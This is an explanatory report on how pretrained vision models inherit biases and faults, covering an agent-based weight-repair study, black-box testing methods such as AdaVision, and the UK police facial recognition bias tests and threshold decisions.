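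Reusing a pretrained model can reduce some biases. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) measured how much vision transformers rely on where something appears in an image. Models fine-tuned from a pretrained network relied on position slightly less than models trained from scratch on the same data. They were also more accurate, and their advantage was largest on the datasets with the strongest position bias. Refusing to use pretrained models would therefore lower accuracy and could leave a developer with more position bias.

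### Shortcuts learned without labels

Many of the models that developers now reuse learned from unlabeled images. These models can still learn shortcuts, because self-supervised training also involves a task that the network can solve in an unintended way. Suppose the task is to give matching outputs for two crops of the same X-ray. Every scanner leaves its own faint noise in the image, so the network can use the noise to match the crops without representing the lungs. Its embeddings will then tend to group X-rays by scanner. If a hospital uses one scanner mainly for emergency patients, and those patients have pneumonia more often, a pneumonia classifier built on these embeddings could easily learn to rely on the scanner.

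Researchers call a model that is right for the wrong reasons a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) looked for this effect in models that learn what normal images look like and flag unusual ones, such as a photo of a damaged product. The study computed which pixels had led each model to flag an image and compared them with the pixels people had marked as abnormal. Every model relied on the wrong pixels in at least some cases, in different ways. Combining several models reduced the problem.

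Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, extended the search to unsupervised learning more generally and concluded that such effects are widespread there. They consider this a particular concern because many downstream applications can rely on one unsupervised model. Unlike a shortcut in a classifier, which affects only that classifier's task, a shortcut in an embedding can affect every product built on it, including those for tasks the vendor never considered and so could not have tested. The developers of these products did not choose the training images.

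Kauffmann and colleagues found the shortcuts with techniques based on layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. This produces a heat map, and as with other heat maps, a developer would still have to confirm a suspected shortcut by changing the image.

### Faults introduced at installation

A model that worked at the vendor can also fail in the product because the new system supplies images in a different format. Some software libraries store a pixel's three colour values in the order blue, green, red instead of red, green, blue. Suppose a unit in the first layer detects red with the weights 0.8 for red, 0 for green and −0.8 for blue. A pure red pixel (1, 0, 0) gives 0.8. If the new system reverses the order, the same pixel arrives as (0, 0, 1), the sum is −0.8, and the unit's activation is zero. The unit now responds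 to blue instead. The program doesn't crash or show a warning, and a model that relies mostly on shapes may lose only a few percentage points of accuracy. If nobody can change the system that delivers the images, someone with access to the weights can correct the error exactly by swapping the first layer's red and blue weights.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, tested whether an AI agent can find and repair such faults. They planted faults in systems built on four public models, two for classification, one for labelling every pixel and one for locating objects. Some faults altered the incoming images, for example by inverting the brightness. Others came from converting the weights to another format, such as storing a small grid of weights back to front. A third kind affected how the next program read the output, for instance by mixing up a box's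 horizontal and vertical coordinates.

The agent, which ran on the language model Claude Opus 5.5, received the weights and a few hundred images. It could run the model at most 50 times, on up to 200 or 500 images each time, but had no copy of the original to compare with. Except in the opening round, nobody told it whether the model had a fault. It had to decide, name the fault and edit the weights. The researchers then scored the edited model on separate images:

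recovery = (edited score − faulty score) / (original score − faulty score)

An edit counted as a repair if its recovery, the share of the lost accuracy it restored, was at least 0.8. If a fault lowers accuracy from 76% to 40% and the edit raises it to 70%, recovery is 30/36, or 0.83.

Over 183 runs, the agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models. It altered none of the 21 sound ones, and no edit lowered a score by more than 0.03 points. A repair followed in 115 of the 124 runs where the agent's diagnosis was correct, and in none where it was wrong. Developers often respond to a drop in accuracy by fine-tuning on a few labelled images, which did more damage than the agent's edits. Full fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of sound classifiers by 1.9 to 13 percentage points.

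In 12 runs, the agent declared a faulty model sound. All 12 involved models without a trustworthy record of what their own activations should look like. Some convolutional networks contain such a record by accident. Their normalisation layers, which rescale activations, store the variance v that each channel had during training. An investigator can measure the variance v̂ on new images and compute each layer's deviation from the record:

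d = median of |log(v̂ / v)| over the layer's channels

If four successive layers have typical ratios of 1.05, 0.97, 2.7 and 3.1 (invented values), their deviations are 0.05, 0.03, 0.99 and 1.13. The deviation jumps at the third layer, so the fault is there. In the two models with a reliable record, the agent never missed a fault, even when the fault reduced performance by only about one percentage point.

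The vision transformer in the study stores no such record, and nine of the 12 misses were on it. The agent could therefore notice a small fault only through a drop in accuracy. For a model that is right 70% of the time, accuracy measured on 500 images has a standard error of about two percentage points. A fault that lowers accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points, as four of the missed ones did, is hard to distinguish from chance variation. To check this explanation, Li and colleagues repeated 12 of the transformer cases and gave the agent activation statistics from the sound model. It then repaired eight and missed none, compared with four repaired and four missed without the statistics.

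The other three misses were on the object detector. It does store variances, but they don't describe its own activations, so the record was misleading. In two of the three cases, the agent found nothing unusual and stopped after a few runs, although the faults had lowered the detector's score by 5 and 9 points. Li and colleagues supplied a correct record for the transformer but not for the detector, so they did not test whether the misleading record explains these misses.

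Some of the agent's failures had causes other than missing records. It often stopped after repairing one fault and overlooked a second, and it sometimes could not put 256 shuffled channels back in order. The agent could also sometimes repair a model without a record. In three models, the researchers reversed the grids of weights in six layers and then overwrote the stored statistics to match the faulty model. The agent still repaired all three because the reversed grids looked different from those in the other layers.

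An ordinary script could do much of this work. After the main rounds, Li and colleagues wrote one using the types of fault and the agent's own solutions. It repaired 30 of 48 faulty models, while the agent repaired 33. On five new types of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired 4. The researchers chose these types because the script did not cover them, so the result shows only that the agent does not need a list of possible faults.

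The planted faults were also probably cleaner than real ones, and the study used only one AI model and three cases per condition. Li and colleagues claim, without giving figures, that trained vision models rarely fail in deployment because of bad weights. The evidence on inherited biases and shortcuts makes this doubtful.

A developer who has the original model should first compare its outputs and weights with those of the installed copy. According to Li and colleagues, this finds most conversion errors directly. A buyer of a sealed product can't inspect or edit the weights, but if the vendor supplies a few test images with their expected scores, the buyer can run them through the installed system and check whether the scores match. The buyer can then detect an installation fault without knowing how the model works.

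### What developers look for

Gao and colleagues compared what developers worry about with what goes wrong. They based their survey questions on the interviews and then sorted 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms, under the same headings. An incident could fall under several headings.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it, of 16 | Average importance in the survey, from 1 to 5 | Share of incidents |
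|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Problems in the pretraining data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |

Irresponsible or unintended use received the lowest importance score of any concern in the survey, and Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay it too little attention. The survey alone is weak support for this conclusion, since every concern averaged between 4.2 and 4.6 and 81% of respondents rated this one very or extremely important. The interviews are stronger evidence, because only six people mentioned it. In 15.1% of the incidents, people had used an unreliable system in a way its makers did not intend.

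The 0.5% for pretraining data doesn't mean inherited faults are rare. The reports come from outside the companies, and someone who sees a wrong output usually can't tell whether the vendor's training images caused it.

In the survey, 96% of respondents rated checking the content of the pretraining data as very or extremely important. But only five of the 16 interviewees described studying information about a model before using it, and only three described examining datasets. Some relied on the vendor's reputation instead. One said of models from Meta that you "don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Fourteen said they tested for failures, but some only tried a few examples picked at random. Many also lacked the means to do more, since respondents rated poor documentation and a shortage of staff as their biggest difficulties.

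These figures apply only loosely to vision developers. Of the survey respondents, 15.1% described a computer vision project, compared with 70.9% for language. The researchers approached 667 people on Hugging Face to get 13 interviews, so those who agreed may care more about failures than most. The researchers also relied on participants' reports of their own habits and did not observe them directly.

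Balayn and colleagues asked 18 practitioners to take over the same computer vision model, which tells blind people which room they are in. An intern had collected pictures of rooms from the web and used them to fine-tune a network pretrained on ImageNet. The participants saw the model's accuracy, a table of which rooms it confused, and some of the pictures with their predicted labels. They then explained how they would decide whether the model was ready for use.

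The researchers had built several faults into the scenario. The web pictures were bright and professional, whereas blind users would take photographs at home with simple cameras. Some objects appeared suspiciously often with one type of room, such as a television in every living room.

Most participants concentrated on reducing the errors they could see in the table. Only two mentioned that the model might perform poorly on natural changes such as darker pictures. Six considered that it might make wrong predictions with high confidence. Three quarters of those with moderate or long experience in computer vision discussed looking for hidden failures only after the interviewer prompted them. Several dismissed the difference between web pictures and home photographs because they would try to get representative training data anyway.

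The participants also had no common standard for when to stop. One wanted more than 95% accuracy because blind people's safety was at stake, while another left the decision to the client. The explanation methods they used were almost always heat maps, and one participant said they would stop looking at heat maps once accuracy reached 99.9%. A model that relies on a shortcut would pass that accuracy check if the shortcut works on the test images.

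The participants blamed errors on the network's design, the new training images, how the intern had prepared them, or the training settings. None of these categories is specific to the pretrained network, although the researchers' list of useful questions includes whether the network's original training data suit the new task. A developer who examines only their own decisions is unlikely to find a bias that came with the model.

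The scenario was hypothetical, and participants had neither the code nor a working model, so some might have noticed more in their real jobs. The interviews date from 2023 or earlier, and habits may have changed since, though Gao and colleagues more recently found similarly uneven testing.

Participants had many theories about why the model confused certain rooms, but only three described testing a theory before acting on it. The others would change the training data or the settings, retrain the model and see whether it improved. One of the three thought the model might be recognising kitchens by the colour white, and would test this by covering everything in a picture that wasn't white and checking whether the probability of "kitchen" went up. This test takes a few seconds and needs only the model's outputs.

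## Testing: finding failures from outputs alone

A developer who suspects that a model recognises kitchens by the colour white can test for that directly. A developer with no particular suspicion can submit many pictures with known answers and count the errors. Both tests need only black-box access, the ability to submit images and see outputs, so they also work on cloud services and sealed products. They can establish how often one version of a model errs on one kind of image at one setting, but they can't prove that the model has no other faults. Counting errors also doesn't explain why the model makes them.

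### What a count of errors can prove

Suppose 2% of a hospital's X-rays come from an old portable machine, and a classifier gets half of these wrong. These errors add 0.02 × 50%, or one percentage point, to the total error rate. If the classifier gets 4% of the other X-rays wrong, the total error rate is 0.98 × 4% + 1%, or about 4.9%.

In a random test of 1,000 X-rays, the hospital would see about 49 errors. That wouldn't look alarming, because a classifier that erred on 4% of all X-rays would make about 40, and chance typically moves such a count by six in either direction. The hospital would find the problem only if it sorted the results by machine, which requires a record of which machine took each X-ray. It would then see about 10 errors in the 20 X-rays from one machine, which puts that machine's error rate between 27% and 73% with 95% confidence. That is enough to stop using the classifier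 on that machine's X-rays.

Now suppose the hospital tests 300 X-rays and the classifier gets every one right. If the true error rate is p and the X-rays are independent, the chance of this is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the classifier's error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 X-rays would be 0.049, and at higher error rates it would be smaller. A hospital that sees no errors in 300 X-rays can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For n X-rays without an error, the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that a classifier errs less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 X-rays without an error. If 2% of the hospital's X-rays come from a portable machine, a random sample would need about 15,000 X-rays to include 300 from that machine. Collecting those 300 deliberately takes far fewer X-rays, but only if someone has thought to test the machine separately.

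The limit applies only to images like the ones in the test. Testing a model on 300 clean X-rays from a vendor's brochure doesn't measure how often it fails in a busy emergency department. The count is also misleading if the hospital checks many groups and reports only the worst. With 20 groups and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A tester who finds a suspicious group should measure it again on new images.

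### A search that follows the failures

These calculations require somebody to have already named the group. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a program that helps people find groups nobody has named.

To find out when Google's cloud service for locating objects misses stop signs, a user can type "stop sign" into AdaVision. AdaVision turns the phrase into an embedding with CLIP, which gives texts and images comparable embeddings, and fetches the closest pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with text. It sends the pictures to Google's service and shows the user the results. The user marks a few as passed, failed or off-topic. A picture is off-topic if it doesn't show a stop sign or isn't realistic for the product.

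In the next round, AdaVision picks up to three of the on-topic pictures, preferably failures, and mixes their embeddings in random proportions into a single direction f. It then searches in a direction between f and the direction t of the typed phrase:

q = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] · f + [sin(λα) / sin α] · t

Here α is the angle between f and t, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The program looks for pictures like the earlier failures when λ is near 0, and for stop signs of any kind when it is near 1. If the first failures showed snow, the next batch will contain more snowy stop signs, and more of them will probably fail. A small classifier learns from the user's marks in under a second and lists likely failures first. After a few rounds the user can give the group a name, such as "stop sign partly covered by snow".

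Once the user has found enough failures of one kind, AdaVision uses the language model GPT-3 to suggest other groups of images to test. It prompts GPT-3 to list, for example, unusual varieties of stop sign, and the prompt includes the names of groups on which the vision model has already failed often.

Forty people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or a related field used AdaVision to test an ImageNet classifier, a captioning model and Google's service. Each had 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and about the same with a plain version that searched only by phrase. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. Twelve people found at least two failing groups with it, compared with one using the plain version. Participants discovered that Google's service failed to detect stop signs and bicycles partly hidden by snow, and that the classifier tended to predict "microwave"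 wherever there was a kitchen counter.

A determined search will turn up some failures in any model, so Gao, Ilharco and colleagues retested the groups on new pictures. For each of 30 groups from six ImageNet categories, they fetched 50 pictures that no user had seen. The classifier failed on 28.5% of these, compared with 1.3% of plain photographs of the same objects. They also tested groups proposed by DOMINO, an automatic method that clusters a model's errors on an existing test set and captions each cluster. Those groups had failure rates of only 7% to 9%, excluding the many whose captions made no sense.

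An older network, ResNet-50, failed on 56.9% of the pictures in AdaVision's groups, although users had found the groups by testing the other classifier. A buyer could therefore start testing with groups that people have already found in other models.

The team also fine-tuned the classifier on 600 pictures from the failing groups. Its accuracy on new pictures from these groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, and its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. But fine-tuning on 600 ordinary web pictures of the same objects raised accuracy on the failing groups to 82.5%, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on finding the failures. This repair also requires access to the model's weights, so a customer of Google's service could only report the problem or avoid using the service in snow.

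A failure rate of 28.5% within a group doesn't show how much the group matters. Snow-covered stop signs might make up 2% of the pictures in one town and none in another, so the deployer has to supply the group's share. The method also depends on the contents of LAION-5B, which covers everyday scenes well. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues warn that it may not suit medical or satellite images, which CLIP probably represents less well too.

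### Generating the test images

*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) describes a way to search for a classifier's failures using generated images. The search does not require a collection of photographs, a person to label them, or access to the classifier's internals.

In one example, the generator makes pictures from the request "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and a ResNet-50 classifies them. The program collects the pictures that the classifier mistakes for a bee, and a captioning model describes each in several short sentences. One description mentions a fly in sharp focus on a yellow flower, with blurred greenery behind it. Each description is a hypothesis about the cause of the error. To test it, the program gives the description back to the generator and measures the error rate on a new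 set of pictures. It then tries the sentences one at a time and drops adjectives from the most promising one, which leaves "it is on a flower".

The team chose three kinds of animal at random and picked one wrong label for each by hand. The classifier's error rates on the generated pictures were:

| Picture requested | Any error | Wrong label chosen by the team |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.48% | Bee: 0.0014% |
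| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | Bee: 0.72% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | Chainlink fence: 0.00047% |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | Chainlink fence: 1.73% |
| Persian cat | 0.11% | Snow leopard: 0.00022% |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | Snow leopard: 0.0032% |

The net makes the label "chainlink fence" 3,721 times more likely. Ratios like this are so large partly because the error almost never happens otherwise. A green background makes the label "snow leopard" 14 times more likely, but even then only about one cat in 31,000 gets that label.

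The generator could have produced flaws that real photographs don't have, so the team looked for the same errors in pictures from Google's image search. The classifier labeled none of 30 photographs of crayfish as a fence, but it gave that label to four of 30 photographs of crayfish in nets. For flies, the number of "bees" rose from none to two. These numbers are too small to prove much. If nets had no effect, four such errors would all fall among the net pictures about one time in 18. The result for flies was stronger with a second image generator, where the number of "bees" among 30 pictures rose from none to nine.

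Generated pictures also tend to be easier to classify than real ones. On photographs from ImageNet, the same classifier misclassified 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish. The comparison between two requests is therefore more useful than either error rate, and 0.48% is not a reliable estimate of the model's error rate on real flies.

Wiles and colleagues point out that their method can find failures but cannot show that there are none. In their own example, the search missed snow. When a person thought to request Persian cats walking in the snow, the total error rate was 8.15%, compared with 0.64% for the green background the program had found. The program's pictures can also be unrepresentative. For example, 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, whereas only about one in 10,000 is blue in nature.

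More recent work, such as RoentMod and the paired bird pictures of Klotz and colleagues, uses generative models to change one property of an image and keep the rest the same. If the edit changes nothing else, a change in the tested model's output is easier to attribute to that property.

### Testing the police face search

For face recognition, people already know which groups to worry about, but it is hard to get enough photographs of each. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how the laboratory tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database.

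The laboratory reused a set of 3,914 photographs that London's Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022. They show 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, who agreed to such tests. Some are in the style of custody photographs, while others are selfies or were taken with smartphones or ordinary cameras. The gallery consisted of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black or white).

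To measure how often the software finds the right person, the laboratory put one photograph of each subject into the gallery and searched with the remaining 3,513. To measure false positives, it searched with all 3,914 photographs, each time leaving the subject's own picture out of the gallery, so any candidate above the match threshold was the wrong person.

The top candidate was the right person in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches when no threshold was set. With a threshold, results depended heavily on its value and on who was in the photograph. The table shows the share of searches that found the right person and the share that returned a wrong one (the false positive identification rate).

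| Group | Right person, threshold 0.9 | Right person, threshold 0.8 | Wrong person, threshold 0.8 | Wrong person, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 99.2% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
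| Everyone | 91.9% | 99.0% | 2.7% | 32.6% |

At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false positives in any group, but the software missed more people. It found 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of white subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. At 0.8, it found nearly everyone, but one in ten searches with a photograph of a Black woman returned somebody else. The false positive rate at 0.8 was also higher for younger people, at 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29 compared with 0.1% for those over 41.

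The laboratory made a dozen main comparisons and didn't correct for their number because it considered this unnecessary. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.004 instead of 0.05. The differences in false positives between Black women and Black men, and between white subjects and the others, easily meet this standard. The overall difference between women (3.8%) and men (1.5%) doesn't, with a p-value of 0.025. It comes almost entirely from Black women, since among Asian subjects the men had the higher rate. At 0.7, though, women had more false positives than men in all three ethnic groups.

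Wilding and Boffey report that the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. This ratio is much less certain than the difference between the two rates. The false positive rate for white subjects as a whole was 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.04%. One would expect this if a single person accounted for all of their false positives, and a second such person could have halved the ratio.

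The absence of false positives at 0.9 calls for similar caution. If the 3,914 searches were independent, the upper limit on the false positive rate would be 3/3,914, or about 0.08%. But the photographs show only about 400 people, and errors on photographs of the same person tend to occur together. The laboratory's standard error for the overall rate at 0.8 is about twice what independent searches would produce, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent searches. Only 60 of the subjects were Black women. Even if none of them caused a false positive, as many as 5% of Black women might still do so.

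### From the test to the police database

The police database holds about 19 million photographs, around 105 times as many as the test gallery, so false matches are more likely there. In the test, 0.2% of searches returned a wrong person at a threshold of 0.85. If every 180,000 photographs carried the same independent risk, that rate would rise to 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁵, or about 19%, in the police database. This estimate is rough because the police database contains a different mix of people and false matches cluster around certain faces. Still, a threshold that gave no false positives in the test could give some in police use.

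The photographs in the test were also better than many that the police have. The subjects mostly faced the camera, and their faces were large and in focus. A still from a shop's ceiling camera may score lower when compared with the right person's custody photograph, and the laboratory notes that the police might need to adjust the threshold for such images.

The people at risk from a false positive are those in the database, who may become suspects. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also counted who appeared as the top candidate. It recalculated the results as if the people in the submitted photographs had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the people police arrest, and concluded that this mix can matter more than the software's bias. In the recalculated results, with a threshold of 0.7, white men were 29% of the top wrong candidates and Black women were 9%.

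But in the arrest figures it used, white men make up 69% of the total and Black women 1%. Black women's share of the wrong candidates was therefore about nine times their share of the people searched for. Part of this gap comes from the test gallery, which had as many photographs of Black women as of white men. Black women were 4% of the top candidates without a threshold, and the rest of the gap appeared when the laboratory applied one.

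The evaluation covered only the software's output. A trained operator and an investigating officer are supposed to compare the faces before anyone acts on a match, and the evaluation didn't measure how many false positives they catch.

### Why the rates differ

The laboratory measured the differences between groups but did not look for their cause. Each of the six groups had about the same number of photographs in the gallery, so the software did not confuse Black women more often simply because there were more of them. The photographers also used the same cameras for everyone.

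Several other explanations remain. Cognitec may have trained the network on too few photographs of Black women, which would leave their embeddings close together. Cameras may record less detail in darker skin, though this alone wouldn't explain why Black men had so few false positives at 0.8. Age could account for part of the difference if the Black women in the sample were unusually young. The laboratory reports results by age and by ethnicity, but not by both together.

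According to Biometric Update, the US standards institute NIST found that the false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group on which the vendor Cognitec did worst, fell from 1.9% to 0.5% between the versions the company submitted in 2018 and 2024. The error rate therefore depends on the software as well as the faces. Cognitec says that, after the version the police use, it completely replaced the part that finds the face in an image. That replacement might explain the improvement, but the training photographs may also have changed, and the lower error rate doesn't show which change was responsible.

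Testers could narrow this down by marking the eyes by hand on all the photographs and searching again. If the false positives for Black women then fell sharply, the face finder would be the cause. The laboratory marked the eyes in 28 photographs with odd results, but only to check those searches. Only Cognitec can say whether its training photographs included enough Black women.

### A threshold raised and lowered

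The police could reduce the false positives without knowing their cause, by raising the threshold. In September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey, police leaders learned from the laboratory's work that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The Home Office had updated the search software in 2021, and its tests the following year had already found more false positives for women than for men, along with seven times as many correct matches.

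The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and the council reversed the change. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the order, but Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later inspection, places both the announcement and the reversal in November 2024.

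The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. At every threshold reported in the laboratory's test, the software found at least 91.9% of the people who were in the gallery. If it did as well on the police's photographs, and only 14 searches in 100 returned anyone, then at most about 15 could have been for people in the database. Before the change, 56 searches in 100 returned someone, so at least about 41 of them would have returned only the wrong people. In that case, almost all the leads the higher threshold removed were false.

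But if real police photographs score much lower than the laboratory's, the higher threshold also removed many correct matches, and the forces had a reasonable complaint. Deciding between these explanations would require a record of which possible matches were correct. The inspectors later found that forces often lacked the information to judge how effectively they used face searches.

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold was in use. The Home Office said that at the police's threshold, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. If that figure comes from the laboratory's results with a threshold, the police's threshold is about 0.8 or lower. At those thresholds, at least 9.9% of the test searches for Black women returned somebody else. The Home Office said the software is more likely to include some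 groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances".

The Home Office published the test in December 2025. The next day, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before. It called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Police leaders had by then known about the bias for more than a year.

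### What happened in 2026

The old software was still in use in 2026. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the Home Office and the police chiefs told the ICO they were addressing the bias with more staff training, oversight reporting, new equality assessments and a plan to replace the algorithm. These measures do not change the existing software's false positive rate, so catching false matches depends largely on the people who check them.

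The policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined those checks and reported in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to confirm a match through further enquiries. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the database, about a third wrongly thought a match counts as evidence of identification or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds couldn't remember any training on facial recognition in the past year. The respondents were 13% of those eligible, so the true figures may differ.

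The inspectors couldn't establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. A year earlier, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. Zero errors in 300 trials is informative because somebody checked all 300, but few forces were checking their searches properly. Each force is supposed to audit 1% of its records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that two forces had audited the correct number, ten had audited more, seven had no auditor, two had an auditor who couldn't open the database, and 22 sent in incomplete returns or none. With more than 300,000 searches a year, wrongful arrests could have gone unreported.

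The replacement algorithm is behind schedule. In December 2025, the Home Office expected to test it early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it should be in operation that year. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, says forces will be able to introduce it from 2027. The inspectorate wants the new national system in place by December 2027. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* identifies the algorithm as Idemia's MBSS and dates its test to December 2025. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that the police are still using the old software at biased settings. The government plans to require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race in any such technology the police use.

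The Home Office now describes the new algorithm as proven to be "without bias". In 2025 it claimed only that police can use the algorithm at settings where results don't vary significantly between groups. A test may find no significant difference because there is none or because the test included too few people. The 2025 claim is also true of the Cognitec software for false positives. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups, although 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for white people returned the wrong person.

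## Access: what weights, data and documents add to testing

How much a tester can learn about a model depends on the kind of access the vendor allows. The National Physical Laboratory learned from test searches how often Cognitec's software returned the wrong person, but not whether the company had trained the network on too few photographs of Black women.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, while white-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access lies in between, as when a cloud service also returns embeddings. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the vendor made and tested the model, such as the training data, the code and the results of internal tests. A tester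 may have only some of these. Someone who downloads a published model may have all the weights but none of the training photographs, and a regulator may have the vendor's test reports but no way to run the model.

### Which questions each kind can answer

| Question | Black-box access | White-box access | Information about how the vendor made the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the model err on a certain group? | Gives the answer, with enough labelled images of the group | Adds nothing to the count | Gives the vendor's own figures, which a tester can check |
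| Why did it make an error? | Shows which changes to the image change the output | Can show which internal features affect the output | Shows what the model could have learned the error from |
| Did the vendor train on the test images? | Gives hints at most | Gives better hints | Gives the answer, if the list of training images is complete |
| Does it suit a new use? | Gives the answer, once there are images from that use | Lets a developer adapt the model | Shows which uses the vendor excluded or never tested |

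An error can have causes in the image, the network and the training data. Covering the metal marker on an X-ray can show that a pneumonia classifier relies on the marker. An engineer with the weights may then be able to find and remove the feature that responds to it. To find out why the network learned this feature, someone has to look at the training X-rays and notice that pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at another.

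The training data alone don't prove what caused the false matches for Black women either. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues point out in *Auditing AI* that the same dataset can produce a discriminatory system or a fair one, depending on how the developer uses it. To confirm that a shortage of photographs of Black women was the cause, Cognitec would have to add more, retrain the network and repeat the test.

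Overlap between test and training images makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 1,000 public X-rays, 300 of which the vendor used to train it. The classifier has memorised those 300 and gets them all right, and it gets 80% of the other 700 right. The measured accuracy is (300 + 560)/1,000, or 86%, which is six points too high. With the vendor's list of training images, the hospital could remove the 300 and recalculate. Without the list, the hospital can look for suspiciously high scores, but testing on its own unpublished X-rays is better.

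### Whether running the model is enough

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that being able to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that interpretability is neither. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The two positions differ mainly in their assumptions about the tester.

Shen starts from the premise that a trained model is a fixed function, which returns the same output whenever it receives the same image. It has no intentions, so trusting it can only mean expecting it to meet some standard. Shen calls this standard a contract. It specifies the kind of images, the measure and the result that counts as success, for example catching at least 90% of pneumonia cases among a hospital's adult patients. If B is all the evidence about the model's behaviour, its trustworthiness is

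P(the model meets the contract | B)

Every such contract concerns inputs and outputs, so anyone who can run the model on suitable images can gather the evidence, even without understanding how it works.

The assumption that the model is a fixed function holds for a downloaded model but not for a cloud service whose vendor can replace the model at any time. Shen also requires that the tester can run the model at will, and ranks a web service that limits queries one level lower. Price rarely prevents testing. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) recorded the outputs and prices of commercial AI services from 2020 to 2022, when Google charged $15 to label 10,000 images. At that price, a test on 3,000 X-rays would cost $4.50, far less than paying radiologists to establish the right answers.

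Shen also assumes that the tester can say what the model should do and obtain images to match. Casper and colleagues object that a model has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the number of possible inputs has more than 362,000 digits. But if a contract specifies average performance, a random sample of a few hundred X-rays can be enough, however many images are possible.

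Sampling is much less useful for testing a contract such as "no slight change to a photograph will make the system match the wrong person". Changes that cause a false match may be extremely rare, so the tester has to search for them. With the weights, one backward calculation gives the gradient, which shows how to alter every pixel value to raise the score. A tester with only black-box access could estimate the same gradient by altering the 150,528 values one at a time. That would take 150,529 runs, or about $226 at Google's price, and a search needs many gradients. Cheaper methods exist, such as working out the changes on a published model and trying them on the closed one, but Casper and colleagues regard many black-box searches as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. Even with the weights, failing to find a change that causes a false match doesn't prove that none exists.

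Shen accepts that knowing how a model works can save a lot of testing. One ImageNet model recognised chocolate sauce partly by the spoons that often appear with it, so anyone who knows this can predict, before collecting any such pictures, that the model will do badly on chocolate sauce without a spoon. Shen thinks such knowledge is good for finding weaknesses but poor for showing that a model will do well, just as nobody approves a drug on theory alone. Casper and colleagues are more hopeful that thoroughly understanding a model could provide evidence that a certain failure doesn't exist, though they call doing this for large models an open challenge.

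Casper and colleagues also want audits to help repair models and trace faults to developers' decisions. Shen replies that developers can fix a model without interpreting it, by changing the training data or the design and measuring the result. A vendor can do that, but a buyer who sees only the model's outputs can't. Shen also advises studying a pretrained model's design and training as well as running it on new data, but that buyer can't study the design or training.

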